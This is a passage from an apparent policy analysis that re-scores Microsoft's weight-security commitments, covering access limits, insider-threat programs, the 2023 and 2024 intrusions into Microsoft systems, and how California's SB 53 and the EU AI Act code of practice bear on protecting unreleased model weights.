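The access point changes more. The 2023 evidence failed the criterion because it didn't address weights specifically or limit access by role. The framework does both. It could be stricter, since someone on a research team doesn't necessarily need the weights, but the researchers didn't require a decision about each employee when they scored other companies.

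The main objection is that Microsoft describes what will happen when a model is rated high risk. Wang and colleagues gave Meta no credit for a stated intention but accepted a standard that Anthropic already applied. Microsoft's rule falls between the two because it is an adopted policy but may not yet apply to any model. If a reviewer required evidence that the access limits were already in force, Microsoft would keep only the point for cybersecurity and its score would fall to 33%.

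The 2023 references to monitoring for internal threats are still the strongest evidence in these documents on insider threats, so the mark remains a close call. The criterion requires a detection program, but protecting weights against insiders could mean restricting what staff can do without monitoring them for misuse. The extra logging on workstations would help with detection, but Microsoft describes it only as a likely measure for critical-risk models.

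This mark is provisional because Microsoft has filed a voluntary report under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international effort that began with the G7 countries. The process's code of conduct calls for insider threat safeguards and secure model weights. If Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes a working program, the zero would become a one and the total would rise to 100%.

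Microsoft's re-read score can't be compared directly with the other companies' published scores, because those companies have also released newer documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares policies from 12 companies and lists weight security as a common element. The 12 include Meta, Cohere and Nvidia, which all scored zero on weight security in the review, so disclosure about weight security may now be much more common.

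### What the intrusions add

Two security failures at Microsoft before the review's cutoff did not affect its score. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts on its cloud service, including those of senior US officials. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state group had accessed some of its corporate email, including that of senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft later reported that the group had also accessed some source code and internal systems.

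Microsoft reported that the intruders took email and, in the second case, source code. It did not list model weights. This doesn't prove that no one reached any weights, but Microsoft's accounts provide no basis for claiming that the intruders stole them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in a 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented the 2023 intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft still hadn't established how the hackers got the key.

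The review didn't count the board's findings because they came from outside the company. Microsoft's own statements about the intrusions could have counted, but none of the three weight-security indicators covers whether a company has had a breach, so the score leaves out evidence of how well Microsoft's controls worked.

The intrusions are relevant because attackers exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's identity and access controls, the same kind of controls it cites as protection for its AI environments. But they can't replace an assessment of how well Microsoft protects its model weights. Microsoft may isolate the weights from its email systems, but it hasn't published enough detail to show how far it does so.

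Microsoft's main response has been the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program it launched in November 2023 and expanded after the board's report. By September 2024, Microsoft reported that it had moved the keys that sign access tokens for its main identity systems into dedicated security hardware and automated their replacement. Services accept those tokens as proof that a user has signed in, so protecting the keys addresses a central weakness in the 2023 attack. This protection may also make model weights safer, but it wouldn't count toward the review's cybersecurity or access points because it isn't specific to weights.

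### What the law now requires

When Microsoft made its promise, no law specifically required it to document how it secured frontier model weights. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required some companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

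These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Microsoft meets the revenue test. It doesn't state in its framework or on the MAI-Thinking-1 model card whether any of its models meets the computing test.

Microsoft appears to have revised its framework with SB 53 in mind. It names the law, along with New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice, in its explanation of the 2026 changes. It also promises to consider updates at least every 12 months and publish material revisions within 30 days, which matches the timing in SB 53.

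SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for weight security, so a company has considerable freedom to choose its controls. It can also remove details from its published framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. But if it doesn't follow the framework it adopted, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a much clearer route to enforcement than the White House commitment offered.

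The law's incident-reporting rule covers unauthorized access to weights only when it results in death or injury, so a company whose weights were stolen would not necessarily have to report the theft.

The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and companies can use the EU code of practice to show compliance. The code's safety and security chapter covers the protection of unreleased weights in more detail than SB 53, including encrypted storage, access limits and insider threats. METR's (2025) sample framework lists encryption and limits on internal access, among other measures, for protecting unreleased weights. A comparison document by METR (2025) lists the EU code and SB 53 as sources for parts of that framework.

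However, the code is voluntary, and this chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that follow it send their security documentation to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Microsoft could therefore meet the chapter's requirements without publishing enough to earn any of the review's three points.

The documents Microsoft reports having published under the code so far fall under a different chapter, on transparency. They are a model card and a training data summary for MAI-Image-1, an image generator. Microsoft has also published data summaries for several models under a separate California law. These disclosures help users understand the models and their training data, but they aren't intended to explain who can access the weights.

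The White House promise expires once regulations cover substantially the same issues. Microsoft could argue that SB 53 and the EU rules already do so for weight security, since SB 53 covers unreleased weights and insider threats, and the EU code addresses each of the promise's three duties.

The argument that the promise still applies is stronger. SB 53 doesn't require companies to limit access by job function or run an insider threat detection program, and the EU code that covers these measures is voluntary. Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The new rules also depend largely on how much computing power went into training a model, while the promise depends on how powerful the model is. Microsoft doesn't claim in its current framework or its 2026 transparency report that the promise has expired.
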